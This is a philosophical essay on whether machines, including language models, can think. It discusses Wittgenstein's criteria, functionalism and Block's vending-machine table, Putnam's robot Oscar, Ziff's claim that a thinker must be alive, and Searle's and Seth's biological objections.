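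The distinction helps with the common argument that everything we know to think has a brain and a computer doesn't. People used "think" correctly for thousands of years before they knew what the brain was for, and Aristotle believed it cooled the blood. Brain activity is thus a symptom of thinking, at least as people first learned the word. Lacking a brain may be a reason to doubt that a computer thinks, but it can't show that the word doesn't apply.

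If facts can override behavioural criteria, no behavioural test can guarantee that something thinks. In the master's thesis *Machines cannot think*, Gell (1966) argues that no test or set of tests is logically sufficient for calling something "capable of thought", and offers this as a further criticism of Turing's imitation game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people sometimes use "the Turing test" to mean purely behavioural conditions that are supposed to be logically sufficient for a mind.

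Gell's conclusion seems right, but it applies to people too. However long I talk to a stranger, nothing he says makes it logically impossible that he is reciting a part without thinking. I still have every reason to believe that he thinks. So the lack of a sufficient test doesn't support the title of Gell's thesis. If a machine meets the usual criteria for thinking, denying that it thinks requires a particular fact that overrides them. For the lookup table, that fact is that somebody wrote all its replies in advance.

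### The argument step by step

Wittgenstein never set out the argument that others have drawn from his remarks. It runs roughly as follows:

1. "Thinks" gets its use from expressive behaviour within a life.
2. It applies only where something could meet the criteria for thinking or fail to meet them.
3. A thing too unlike us can do neither.
4. So it is neither true nor false that such a thing thinks.

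Expressive behaviour is whatever people do or say that shows what they think, such as frowning at a map, turning back, or giving a reason. If the argument works, Jefferson was as confused in denying that valves think as his opponents were in saying that they do. Stuart Shanker, a commentator on Wittgenstein, took the same view of consciousness. In a passage quoted in Nyiri's *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, Shanker says that the concept of consciousness can't be applied to a machine, so it is wrong to say that computers lack it.

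The first premise is plausible as an account of how people learn the word, but the octopus shows why it should not be taken too strictly. An octopus cannot frown, and its life in the sea has little in common with ours. Yet when it tries one grip on the lid of a jar, gives up and tries another, we readily recognise this as working out how to open the jar. We have far less basis for saying that a thought has just struck it. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about a dog, which can believe that its master is at the door, though it is hard to say what would count as its believing that he will come the day after tomorrow. Expressive behaviour can thus support one use of "thinks" without supporting another.

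The second premise is weaker than it looks. The octopus satisfies it, since it could have kept battering the lid in the same way until it tired. A desk, however, can neither meet the criteria for thinking nor fail to meet them in any interesting way. "My desk is not thinking" is a strange thing to say, presumably because nobody had suggested otherwise, but it still seems true. Similarly, it is true that the number 3 is not red, although it has no colour. The desk can't be thoughtless in the sense in which a careless driver is, just as the stone can't be blind. The premise therefore supports the claim that we would have no grounds for calling such a thing a thinker, but concluding that "it thinks" is neither true nor false takes an extra assumption. Without that assumption, the word remains true of people and false of desks, which is all that the first condition for a distinguishing sense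 requires.

The argument then depends on the third premise, and on how unlike us a thing has to be before "thinks" no longer applies to it. In *Only of a Living Human Being* (2021), Cockburn recalls a television programme about a giant squid under threat from another creature, presumably a person with a video camera. The squid's response immediately and powerfully struck him as fear. He did not first establish that squid have the right kind of nerves and then infer that this one was afraid. Wittgenstein similarly describes our response to other people as an attitude towards a soul, not an opinion that they have one.

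The squid is good evidence that a creature very different from us in body and ancestry can still meet a criterion at first sight. It is weaker evidence that first impressions can be trusted, since people also see fear in a cartoon triangle that darts away from a bigger one. Unlike the triangle, the squid has further behaviour we can check after the film stops. It can hide, stay away from the place, or calm down when the danger passes, and if it did none of these things we would begin to doubt our first impression. Fear is also different from thought, and someone who sees at once that a squid is frightened may not know what, if anything, it thinks about the camera.

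A correspondence is the opposite case to the squid, with plenty of language and no visible body. Suppose I have exchanged letters for ten years with a woman I have never seen, and I have no doubt that she thinks. Then I learn that a language model wrote all the letters. I would certainly take back my belief that her tooth ached in March, because there was no tooth, and probably my belief that she grieved when her sister left. But one letter contains an argument that the narrator of a novel must be lying, because he could not have seen a document he describes. That reason still supports the conclusion, and something had to arrive at it. I may still decide that the model did not work it out, for example if I find the same argument in a published review in its training text, but the lack of a body does not seem to settle the question.

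Words for sensations depend more on a body than words for reasoning do, and Wittgenstein's most persuasive examples are about sensations. Children seem to have noticed the difference. Sherry Turkle, who studied children growing up with computers in the early 1980s, found that the older ones said computers could think but not feel.

A defender of the third premise can reply that opinions belong to a life too. If a man says that a bridge is safe but refuses to set foot on it, we doubt that he thinks so. Wittgenstein asks whether someone could feel ardent love for one second, no matter what came before or after, and his point seems to hold for many beliefs as well. But some beliefs need less of a life than others. A person shows that she thinks a bridge is safe by walking across it, whereas she shows that she thinks there is no largest prime number almost entirely through what she says, writes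 and calculates. A system that only exchanges text has about as much chance as a mathematician to show the second opinion, though little chance to show the first.

The third premise also has a logical gap. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, reports a version of the argument by a philosopher named Casey: we may call only human beings and things sufficiently like them thinkers, machines are not sufficiently like human beings, and so we may not call machines thinkers. Casey points out that this excludes only existing machines. To exclude all machines, the second step would have to say that no machine could ever be sufficiently like us. That turns a claim about the meaning of a word into a prediction about what engineers will manage to build, and nobody can know in advance that it is true, especially when "sufficiently like" is so vague.

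### Which resemblance counts

Wittgenstein glosses "resembles" as "behaves like", and he means it. In a notebook of 1931, which Nyiri quotes, he writes that he can clearly imagine a machine that behaves in every detail like a man in pain, or rather, that he can call another person's body a machine that has pain. In *Zettel* he finds it perfectly natural to suppose that no process in the brain corresponds to thinking. Most neuroscientists would think him wrong about brains, but the remark shows that he was far from making the right kind of brain part of the meaning of "thinking".

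§281 therefore gives little reason to deny that a robot organised exactly like us, but made of something else, could think. If it grew up among people, worked, quarrelled and changed its mind, it would behave like a living human being. Learning what its head was made of would surprise us but would not change that. Paul Ziff's claim that a thinker must literally be alive is much stronger.

A strange way of life causes more trouble. Wittgenstein writes in the *Investigations* that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. The lion is a mammal with a brain much like ours, so the difficulty must come from how it lives and what matters to it. Wittgenstein surely didn't doubt that lions see, or that they can be afraid. He doubted that we could understand what a lion's sentences would mean. This is a serious problem for saying *what* a very different creature thinks, but less of a problem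 for saying *that* it thinks. Similarly, someone watching people argue in a language she does not know can tell that they are thinking without knowing what they think.

A language model presents almost the opposite problem to the lion. It uses our sentences in ways we can follow, but it doesn't eat or age, and it never had to learn which mushrooms are poisonous by watching someone fall ill. Its behaviour closely resembles ours, but only over a small part of human life, even when software tools let it do more than converse. Wittgenstein doesn't say how much of human behaviour a thing must share before "thinks" applies to it. Given what he says about the branches of "thinking", the answer probably differs from one branch to the next.

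Ordinary speakers don't follow his gloss exactly. Livengood and Sytsma describe experiments in which people were generally willing to say that a simple robot sees, but unwilling to say that it feels pain if its body was hard and metallic. They were mildly willing to say that it felt pain when it had soft, fleshy "hands". People seem to consider material as well as behaviour when they attribute pain.

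### Whole animals and their parts

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker developed §281 into a rule about wholes and parts. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that when scientists write that the brain believes, decides or interprets things, their sentences make no sense if taken literally, because mental words apply to a human being or other animal as a whole. A woman can frown at a map, ask the way and turn back, but her brain can do none of these things, so nothing would count as her brain thinking or failing to think. In a passage that Nyiri quotes, Anthony Kenny had earlier made the same complaint about experts who apply words for complete human beings or animals to brains or "electrical systems".

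The rule gives a sensible result for the octopus. Most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms, and a severed arm will still pull away from a pinch. But the whole animal explores a jar, using its arms, so we don't have to conclude that its brain and eight arms are nine separate thinkers.

The American philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle both replied to Bennett and Hacker in an exchange published in 2007 as *Neuroscience and Philosophy*. Dennett agreed that parts of a brain do not believe or decide things in the full sense. He had already distinguished explanations of what a person does from explanations of what her parts do in 1969. But he thought parts can do something like believing or deciding in a reduced form, and that scientists who describe them this way make claims they can test. In his view, whether such talk makes sense depends on how well it works, and nobody can rule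 it out in advance by consulting the rules of English.

Searle objected that Bennett and Hacker had confused thinking with how we tell that someone is thinking. He argued that we learn about other people's pains and thoughts from their behaviour, but the pains and thoughts are not themselves behaviour, and they take place in the brain. It can still be the person who thinks, just as a person digests food although most of the digestion happens in the gut.

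Searle's point is a good objection to anyone who infers from behavioural criteria that thinking has nothing to do with the brain. But Bennett and Hacker can still say that the thinker is the person, not one of the person's organs. Dennett's reply is more damaging to their rule, but if a group of nerve cells decides things in a reduced sense, someone has to say how far that sense can be reduced before "decides" means only that one thing happened rather than another.

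Neither side's position excludes machines as such. A robot is a whole with its own behaviour, so someone who accepts the rule can ask whether the robot thinks, but not whether its processor does. The rule is harder to apply to a language model, because it is unclear what the whole is. In §361 Wittgenstein imagines a chair that is thinking to itself and asks where it does so: in one of its parts, in the air around it, or nowhere. We ask this about the chair, but not about a man, because we don't know how the chair is supposed to be like a person.

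The same network can hold thousands of conversations at once. Suppose it gives up a claim when one user points out a mistake, but keeps defending the same claim to another user. If the thinker is whatever takes part in a single conversation, then one thinker has changed its mind and another hasn't. If the thinker is the whole network, it's unclear whether it has changed its mind. We don't know what would count as a change of mind until someone says which of these is supposed to be like a person, so Wittgenstein's question about the chair is a fair one.

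### Hostile and friendly readers

Commentators disagree about whether Wittgenstein was an enemy of artificial intelligence. Penco sorts them into antagonists and compatibilists, and counts himself a compatibilist. The antagonists include Hubert Dreyfus, who argued from the 1970s onwards that nobody can program a form of life, Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities in which words have their use. Dreyfus was writing about systems that followed rules written by their programmers. It is less clear how far his objection applies to networks that have not lived our life but have learned from an enormous written record of it.

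Compatibilists start from Wittgenstein's attack on the idea that thinking is a hidden process that accompanies speech. In the *Blue Book* he describes thinking as operating with signs, and says that when we think by writing, we can correctly call it an activity of the hand. Penco finds this not too far from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 hypothesis that a physical system that manipulates symbols has what it needs for intelligence. But he also warns against treating human and artificial intelligence as the same thing. The warning is necessary because Wittgenstein was describing varied human activities, not how to build a thinker, and added that one has to look at what operating with symbols amounts to in each case.

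Proudfoot and Copeland, in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, reject the attempt to treat Wittgenstein as an early cognitive scientist. In their view, his criticisms of the old picture of the mind as an inner realm apply just as much to the newer picture of it as a computation. Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, finds him ambivalent. Wittgenstein kept returning to devices such as the pianola, a piano that plays from a roll of punched paper, as models of how a mind might work. But he came to see that they could not explain meaning, because a broken pianola also responds to the roll, and nothing in the mechanism alone determines which notes are correct. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to explain meaning by examining a mechanism, but it also arises for the human brain, so it gives no special reason to deny that machines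 think.

Juliet Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, rejects the usual story that Wittgenstein and Turing were opponents. They talked in Cambridge in the summer of 1937, and she argues that Wittgenstein's later remarks about machines grew out of those discussions and were not an attack on Turing. Ten years later Wittgenstein wrote of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate." Turing's 1936 paper had analysed computation by describing a person who follows rules step by step, without needing any insight. For Floyd, the remark acknowledges that Turing had put human activity at the foundation of logic. Shanker reads it as a reminder that following a rule mechanically differs from following a mechanical rule. The remark is short enough to support either reading, and Floyd's did not persuade the biographer Ray Monk, who defends the usual story.

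On Floyd's reading in *Revisiting the Turing Test* (2022), Wittgenstein in the mid-1930s treated "Can a machine think?" as a question about the use of words that was not yet clear and needed careful investigation. She takes Turing's game to be a social experiment in how people talk to one another when machines are present. She also takes Turing to be showing that nobody can prove that machines *can't* think, because such a proof would first require a clear enough concept of thought. This is an equally good objection to the step-by-step argument, which assumes that we already know where the concept stops applying, and to anyone who claims to have proved that machines do think.

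Nyiri, writing in the late 1980s, found a further possibility in §360, where Wittgenstein tells the reader to look at the word "to think" as a tool, since people can put tools to new uses. Nyiri expected people to begin ascribing a kind of thinking to computers if computers came to do things that require intelligence in people, and if people's attitudes to computers changed along with this. He was right, but he called the change "a shift in the meaning" of the words. If the meaning shifts, people who say that computers think are no longer saying what Jefferson denied. Nyiri took the existing rules to exclude machines, except in a figurative sense. But if §281 is a guide to those rules, they tie mental words to whatever behaves like a living human being. A machine that came to behave that way would satisfy them, and "thinks" could apply to it without any change of meaning.

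## Does it matter what a thinking thing is made of?

A machine could behave like a human being but be nothing like one inside. Jefferson's remarks left it unclear whether hormones matter as particular chemicals or only for what they do in the brain. Anyone who prefers the second view needs a way to describe how a system works without mentioning what it is made of. In the 1960s, philosophers borrowed one from the theory of computing machines.

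### A machine that sells drinks

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and has two internal states, S1 and S2. A *machine table* lists what it does in each state when a coin goes in.

| Coin | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing and goes into S2 | Gives a Coke and goes into S1 |
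| Dime | Gives a Coke and stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, and goes into S1 |

Suppose the machine is in S1 and a customer puts in a nickel. Nothing comes out, but the machine goes into S2. If she adds another nickel, she gets her Coke and the machine returns to S1. If she adds a dime instead, she gets her Coke and a nickel in change. S2 in effect records that someone has already paid five cents. Without such a record, the machine could not respond to the same coin in two different ways.

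The table doesn't specify what S1 and S2 are physically. Being in S1 just means being in the first of two states that have these relations to each other, to the coins and to the drinks. The two states might be two positions of a gear in one machine, and the open and closed positions of a relay (an electrically operated switch) in another. A biologist could perhaps build such a machine from a few neurons. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, adds that the parts could even be scattered all over the world and communicate by radio. All these machines have the same functional organisation, and each *realises* the table.

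To realise a table, a system must do more than go through a series of changes that someone can match to the table afterwards. *What is functionalism?* (Block 1996), an encyclopedia entry, describes a machine that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of ones. Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice. They could call the water's state at the first shout S1 and at the second S2, and treat the heat the bucket gives off each time as the answers "odd" and "even". But the bucket hasn't counted anything, because nothing about it ensures that a different input would have produced the right output. The drinks machine meets this requirement, because when it is in S1 and gives nothing for a nickel, it would have given a Coke for a dime.

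### From drinks to minds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that what kind of mental state something is depends on the role it plays in a system, not on what it is made of. In the simplest version, each mental state is a state in a machine table, though the table would have to be far more complicated than one for a vending machine that sells drinks.

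Multiple realisability follows from this. If believing that it is raining is a state in such a table, then anything that realises the table can have the belief. A creature without a brain could presumably realise the table, so the belief can't be a type of brain state, even if every human who has it is in some brain state or other.

Things made of different materials can share a physical property. Block's example is temperature, which can be the same in wood, metal and glass because their molecules can have the same average energy of motion. So the fact that things made of different materials can share mental states does not show that those states aren't physical. The functionalist's argument is that nobody can think of a physical property that every possible machine in S1 would have and nothing else would. Block takes this to put the burden of proof on those who believe there is one. That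 seems fair for the drinks machine, but no one has ever written a machine table for a human being, so multiple realisability is less certain for thoughts than for selling drinks.

If it does hold for thoughts, "thinks" could mean the same thing when applied to very different materials. Block reports that the American philosopher David Lewis compared "pain" to "the winning number". The winning number may be 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. These numbers share no mathematical property that makes them winners, yet "winning" means the same in both lotteries. Similarly, a state of some neurons and a state of some circuits could both be pain because they play the same role. If "thinks" works the same way, it can mark the same difference among robots as among people, as the third condition for a distinguishing sense requires.

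Whether some mental words apply to a thing depends on more than its present organisation. Block observes that if a man remembers his bar mitzvah, a newly made, cell-for-cell copy of him does not, because the copy never had one. The same is true of "know" and other words that imply some success. A thing's origin can therefore affect whether it remembers, even if its material doesn't.

None of this shows that anything with a machine table thinks. We could call S1 "wanting a dime" and S2 "wanting a nickel", but no functionalist believes that a drinks machine wants anything. Making the table a little more psychological doesn't help much. In one toy theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. An engineer could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a recorded "ouch", a movable brow and two internal states connected in this way,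 and it would feel no pain. Functionalists rightly reply that a serious theory would be much richer, but we would still need a reason to believe that anything that fits the richer theory has a mind, and the table doesn't provide one.

### Oscar

Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, considered the case most favourable to the machine. His robot Oscar is *psychologically isomorphic* to a human, which means that the same psychological states and laws best explain how both behave. Oscar may be completely different physically. Where a human who sees something red is in some brain state, Oscar has flip-flop 72 switched on. A flip-flop is a circuit that stays in one of two states until something changes it.

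Two people can obey the same psychological laws and still behave differently, partly because such laws only make some behaviour more likely. Obeying these laws is also different from having a mind. The engineer Claude Shannon had built mechanical mice to model a theory of conditioning. Putnam accepted that they had a psychology but thought nobody would call them alive or conscious. He therefore began by writing that Oscar has the "sensation" of red, in what he called raised-eyebrow quotes, and asked whether anyone could justify removing them. He used "conscious" as shorthand for having thoughts, feelings, attitudes and character traits, so he was also asking whether Oscar thinks.

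He first dismissed some popular arguments against Oscar. One is that a robot only plays back behaviour, as a phonograph plays back music, so if we laugh at its joke, we are really appreciating its programmer's wit. This might be true of a robot with a library of routines its programmer had imagined in full detail, which is close to what the conversing lookup table is. But Oscar can learn. Suppose he starts out as helpless as a newborn baby, grows up among people and one day makes up a joke. The programmer invented a system that could produce new jokes, not the joke itself, and may be no better at predicting that system than a psychologist is at predicting people.

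A newer version of this argument is that when a language model makes a good joke, we are appreciating the wit of the people who wrote its training data. Putnam's reply works only if the joke is new. Children also learn from other people's jokes, so if the joke is new, the model's training is a weak objection.

Another argument is that a robot has no real character, because someone could reprogram it at any time to behave in the opposite way. Putnam answered with the example of a criminal whom brain surgery turns into a good citizen. If the man can still learn, develop and perhaps even go back to crime, he still has a character of his own. Since Oscar has the same psychology as a human being, he is no more reprogrammable than one.

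Both arguments rely on someone having made the robot and chosen its behaviour in advance. But we could discover, however unlikely it is, that superintelligent creators made us and anticipated everything we would say. We would hardly conclude that we had never had a thought. There could also be robots whose makers did not choose their behaviour in advance. The arguments therefore don't separate all robots from all people.

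The philosopher Kurt Baier objected that when I say something looks red to me, I say it because I *know* I am having a certain sensation, whereas a robot's internal state merely causes it to produce the words. Putnam replied that a robot can also have an internal state that plays the part of knowing, and another that plays the part of wanting to tell someone. Its words can depend on these states just as mine depend on my knowledge and wishes. This answers Baier's claim that the causes have a different structure, but it leaves open the original question, which now becomes whether the robot's "knowing" is knowledge.

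Putnam was just as critical of the arguments in Oscar's favour. One is that mental words get their meaning from an everyday theory of human behaviour, so if Oscar fits the theory as well as we do, the words apply to him in exactly the same sense. Putnam objected that "I am in pain" would then be partly a hypothesis, since the theory might be false, and it would make sense to say, "I think I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure." He thought part of the meaning of "pain" comes from its use in reporting one's own pain.

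This objection seems weaker for thinking than for pain. "I think I believe him, but I'm not sure" is an ordinary remark, and people sometimes learn what they think of a friend's plan by noticing that they keep making excuses not to join in. So the idea that a word gets its meaning from a role is more plausible for opinions than for toothache.

Putnam found no good argument on either side, so he concluded that we must decide whether Oscar is conscious rather than discover it. But he first had to deal with an argument that Oscar is the wrong sort of thing to be conscious.

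### Must a thinker be alive?

Putnam had heard this argument from the American philosopher Paul Ziff in conversation, and took care to say that Ziff might not accept it in that form. It has three premises:

1. What is not alive cannot be conscious.
2. Structure, not behaviour, determines whether something is alive.
3. Oscar has the structure of a mechanism, and a mechanism is not alive.

It follows that Oscar is not conscious. The second premise is the new one, and the example for it is something in a garden that looks and grows like a flower. If we took it apart and found wheels, vacuum tubes and tiny furnaces, we would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant.

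Ziff's own article, "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), relies more on how we speak. He wrote that there could be "a broken-down robot but not a dead one", and that only living creatures can literally have feelings. He also argued that we could program a robot to act tired no matter what it had been doing, so we could not learn how it felt from its acting tired. In conversation he seems to have separated the point about life from the one about programming, and Putnam's reply about reprogramming does not affect the point about life. Progress in engineering does not affect it either. As Okamoto (2018) observes in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, Ziff's argument does not depend on any particular technological premise.

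Ziff's article is mainly about feelings, but he also denied that robots would literally reason, because he held that only persons can reason. That claim is separate from the claim that only living things can feel, and it needs its own defence.

J. J. C. Smart, a philosopher then at Adelaide, replied to Ziff in the same year. He suggested that if Genesis were literally true, Adam and Eve would be artefacts, but we would not conclude that they had no feelings. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that nothing manufactured can be alive. It is less effective against the version of the argument in Putnam's paper, because the God of Genesis makes creatures of flesh and blood, with the structure of living things.

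Putnam's counterexample is a pair of androids that fit the same psychological theory and were designed for the same purpose and programmed to the same extent. One is made of soft, protoplasm-like stuff and the other of hardware. On Ziff's account, we may have to say that the soft one is alive and conscious and the hard one is a machine that is neither. Putnam did not believe that the meaning of "alive" requires this verdict. In the flower's case, he said, we have little besides structure to go by because plants don't do much. With something that acts like an animal or a person, we also consider how its behaviour is organised. The two kinds of criteria conflict in Oscar's case, which would explain why he seems obviously a machine to some people and obviously alive to others.

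Putnam's example shows that softness is a poor reason for calling one android conscious and the other not. But someone who sides with Ziff can argue that what matters is whether an android takes in food, repairs itself, grows and dies, as living things do. Softness alone would not make an android alive by this standard, and a hard android that did all of this might be alive. Putnam's example does not test this view because it does not specify whether either android does any of these things.

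The first premise also looks doubtful as a claim about meaning, although Putnam accepted it. People tell stories about ghosts who are dead but still scheme and remember. There may be no ghosts, but these stories aren't contradictory, as a story about a married bachelor would be. Putnam made a similar point about robots. We can imagine a robot that thinks, hates people or falls in love, so the claim that Oscar is alive may be false, but it isn't contradictory.

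A defender of Ziff's conclusion can give up the claim about contradiction and appeal to evidence instead. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) holds that we can literally ascribe psychological states only to living creatures, because a subject's biological nature affects what we can infer about its psychology from its behaviour. For example, a dog that limps is protecting an injured leg, but a toy dog that limps may only have a loose screw. This is right about the toy, but the toy does nothing else that an injured dog does, such as licking the leg or avoiding the stairs. If a robot dog did all of this, and for reasons that fitted together as a dog's do, it would no longer be clear that learning about its insides should change our minds about its psychology.

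The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) argues that our evidence that other people have experiences does not depend on assumptions about what is inside them. A child who has never heard that people are biological organisms has as much reason, or very nearly as much, to believe that her mother is in pain. By the same standard, the behaviour of Harry, an imaginary humanlike machine, is strong evidence that he has experiences too. Further facts could override this evidence, however, and some scientists and philosophers think that his lack of a living brain is such a fact.

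### The powers of a brain

John Searle argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following written rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese characters. People outside find the answers excellent, but he understands no Chinese. Since the rules could be those of any program, he concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running one. He inferred that brains must produce understanding through their *causal powers*, much as other organs make milk or digest food.

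Many critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese. But even if Searle's argument succeeds, it does not establish which materials can produce thought. He allowed that Martians might think with brains made of quite different stuff, and considered this an empirical question. So being made of metal would rule out thought in Oscar only if metal can't do whatever neurons do to produce it, and Searle did not say what that is.

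Kary and Mahner, in *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?*, deny that anything but a working brain can think. They distinguish a thing's *activities*, the changes it goes through, from its *roles*, its effects on other things in a larger process. Rhythmic contraction is an activity of the heart, and pumping blood is one of its roles. A pump can replace a heart because different devices can play the same role, but activities "simply are what they are". They hold that thinking is an activity of the brain. A computer that models a fire does not get hot, and a computer that models digestion does not break down food. In their view, a computer that modelled a person's thinking perfectly would not be thinking either, even if it could replace that person at a cocktail party.

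Burning and pumping depend on more than an abstract pattern, but this doesn't show that thinking does too. If a computer models someone adding 17 and 25, the result is a real sum. Kary and Mahner call this reply a distraction, because sums and solutions are abstract objects while thinking is a concrete process. But working out a sum is also a concrete process, and the question is whether it is like burning and pumping in this respect. Kary and Mahner assume the answer when they say that thinking is "simply a brain process".

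Their digestion example allows for a wider range of systems than their conclusion does. They suggest that to digest something is to break it down chemically and store the released energy in other molecules, and they accept that breweries and many chemical factories do this. Digestion thus requires certain chemical changes but not a stomach. Thinking might similarly require some kind of physical process that happens in brains but could happen in other things too. Until someone says what kind of process it is, the comparison gives us no reason to conclude that only brains can think.

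In "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. The same program can run on many computers, but a brain has no such clear division between program and hardware. Its activity continually changes its structure, and its cells must keep themselves alive while they signal to one another. Seth also thinks that brains predict and regulate the state of the body, and that experience begins in this process, as moods and feelings related to staying alive. He therefore considers conscious AI unlikely on its present course, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

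A functionalist can accept most of these facts. If signalling and self-maintenance can't be separated in a brain, then a description of the brain's functional organisation should include self-maintenance, and an artificial system might have that organisation too. Seth's best answer is that self-maintenance, like digestion, is a physical process that a system can't carry out by manipulating symbols that represent it. A robot might maintain itself physically, but a program doesn't if it runs on a server that people repair and power. This argument gives a more definite reason for doubt than Searle's appeal to unspecified powers, but it still needs evidence that self-maintenance produces experience and doesn't merely accompany it in every animal we have studied.

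### Does thinking require consciousness?

Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, and warns that we easily assume they go together because they do in us. So someone can accept everything he says about consciousness and still believe that an unconscious machine works things out. Biological arguments count against machine thought only if thinking requires consciousness.

Thinking most plausibly requires awareness when a thought suddenly strikes someone. A man who suddenly realises that he has left the oven on is aware of the thought, and it is hard to see what would be left of the event if he weren't. Holding an opinion least plausibly requires awareness, since a woman can have an opinion about the last train while she is asleep.

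Searle later argued that an unconscious state is mental only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious, which would make even the sleeping woman's opinion depend on consciousness. Her opinion meets this condition because she can wake up and consciously judge that the train leaves at eleven. Her brain also regulates her breathing while she sleeps, but nobody says that it thinks about breathing. So perhaps a thinker must be *capable* of consciousness, although not every thought has to be conscious.

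That would explain the difference between the opinion and the breathing, but so would the way her opinion about the train combines with her other opinions and her wishes. If she wants to get home and learns that it is half past ten, her opinion about the train gives her a reason to leave. Whatever regulates her breathing does not give her reasons for anything. This difference could exist in a machine that was never conscious, so it's not clear that consciousness is needed to explain it.

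Working something out is harder to judge. Doing a long sum usually feels like something, but we check whether someone worked out the answer by looking at the steps and how each led to the next, not by asking how they felt. A shopkeeper who adds up the bill while thinking about his holiday has still worked it out. But everyone we learned the word "thinks" from was conscious, so we have never had to settle whether consciousness is required for this kind of thinking or just always accompanies it in humans. In this sense of the word, there may well be no settled answer to whether an unconscious machine thinks, even if we know exactly how it arrives at its answers.

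### What Oscar leaves out

Oscar differs from us in material and origin but is organised the same way. Real machines nearly always differ from us in organisation too, as does the octopus. Even if Putnam showed that being made of metal does not prevent something from thinking, he did not show how much of our organisation it needs to think.

Requiring exactly the same organisation would be too strict even for people. Suppose two neighbours stub their toes, and one says "damn" while the other says "darn". This difference can be mentally significant, so a full theory of each neighbour has to include it. But if a mental state is defined by all its relations, the neighbours' pains are different states because they have different effects. Their wishes to avoid pain then differ too, and so do the beliefs connected with those wishes. Block, who raised the problem together with Jerry Fodor, notes that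 the two neighbours would share almost no mental states. Since neighbours obviously do share opinions, functionalists need a looser standard that ignores some differences. Oscar's case doesn't help them choose one, because his organisation is exactly the same as ours.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected to functionalism on the grounds that the less a creature's nervous system physically resembles ours, the less tempted we are to say it has sensations. Block replies that Kim's examples are all creatures with a much more primitive organisation than ours, which may explain our reluctance. This is a fair defence of Oscar, but it doesn't help defend a system whose organisation is unlike ours without being obviously more primitive.

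Developers can move a language model from one maker's chips to another's with little effect on what it does, and few people would expect the move to change whether it thinks. Most doubts about whether it thinks would remain even if its network were made of living cells, because they concern whether it gets from a question to an answer in a way that resembles reasoning, and whether it has anything stable enough to call an opinion.

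## Is it a discovery or a decision that a machine thinks?

Putnam ended his 1964 paper by claiming that no fact about Oscar, the robot with a human psychology, settles whether Oscar is conscious, and that people have to decide. Since his "conscious" covers thoughts as well as feelings, the claim applies to thinking too. If he was right, two people who knew everything about such a robot could disagree about whether it thinks without either claim being true.

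### Robots and ROBOTS

Putnam argued against what he called the "know-nothing" view, that Oscar may or may not be conscious and we can never find out which. The view is tempting because each of us seems to know from our own case what the question means. I can imagine, for example, looking down and seeing bright metal feet. Putnam replied that I am then imagining being a human who mistakes himself for a robot, as a child brought up in a suit of armour might.

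He added that a sentence can make sense without being true or false. We understand "The present King of France is bald", but he held that the sentence, as people normally use it, has no truth value because France has no king. We could give it one by adopting a convention, and more than one convention would work.

Putnam's main argument is a story in which a community of robots like Oscar builds its own machines, which he calls ROBOTS, and regards them as mere machines. A robot philosopher who knows the complete physical and psychological description of a ROBOT asks whether ROBOTS are conscious. It can picture being a conscious ROBOT, and it can also picture a ROBOT that has no conscious experience. It concludes that either may be true and that no robot will ever know.

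Putnam expected us to see that the robot philosopher is mistaken. It can already answer every reasonable question about ROBOTS, and has no reason to believe in a further, hidden property that they might have or lack. Its question seems like a further one only because it is grammatical and the robot can imagine both answers. Putnam then claimed that we stand to robots exactly as the robots stand to ROBOTS, so our question also "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until we do, "robots are conscious" has no truth value.

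The decision would leave plenty to discover. Once people had accepted Oscar, they could find out whether he thought a bridge was unsafe the same way they find out what other people think. If they rejected him, nothing would count as his thinking so. Putnam preferred to accept robots, because discriminating between hard and soft bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. But he presented this as a preference, since his aim was to find out what our concepts are, not to improve them.

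The weak point of the story is the claim that the two positions are exactly alike. Suppose the robots have no real sensations. Then their question about ROBOTS may well be empty, but ours is different, because we do have sensations and can ask whether Oscar has them too. If the robots do have real sensations, their question may have a true answer that they can't reach. Either way, only someone who already doubts that there is a further fact will find the comparison convincing. The failure of every argument about Oscar is also weak evidence against a further fact, since Fermat's last theorem was true even though nobody could prove it for more than three centuries.

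The story is more persuasive about thinking than about sensation. If a robot knows how a ROBOT got from a map to a route, including which roads it considered and what it would have done if one had been closed, it is hard to say what else the robot would need to know to tell whether the ROBOT worked out the route. But this may be because those facts already make it true that the ROBOT did. There would then be nothing left to discover or decide, just as a complete drawing of a triangle leaves no open question about whether it has three sides.

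It is also odd for the answer to depend on membership of a linguistic community. A dog is not a member, but it can believe that its master is at the door without our deciding anything. Some slave-owners refused to treat the people they owned as fellow members of any community, but those people still thought. Putnam could answer that enslaved people were always among the clear cases of thinkers, and that he was only discussing robots. That reply is reasonable, but it suggests that the answer depends on how much a thing has in common with the clear cases, and that we should decide whether to admit it to the community on that basis.

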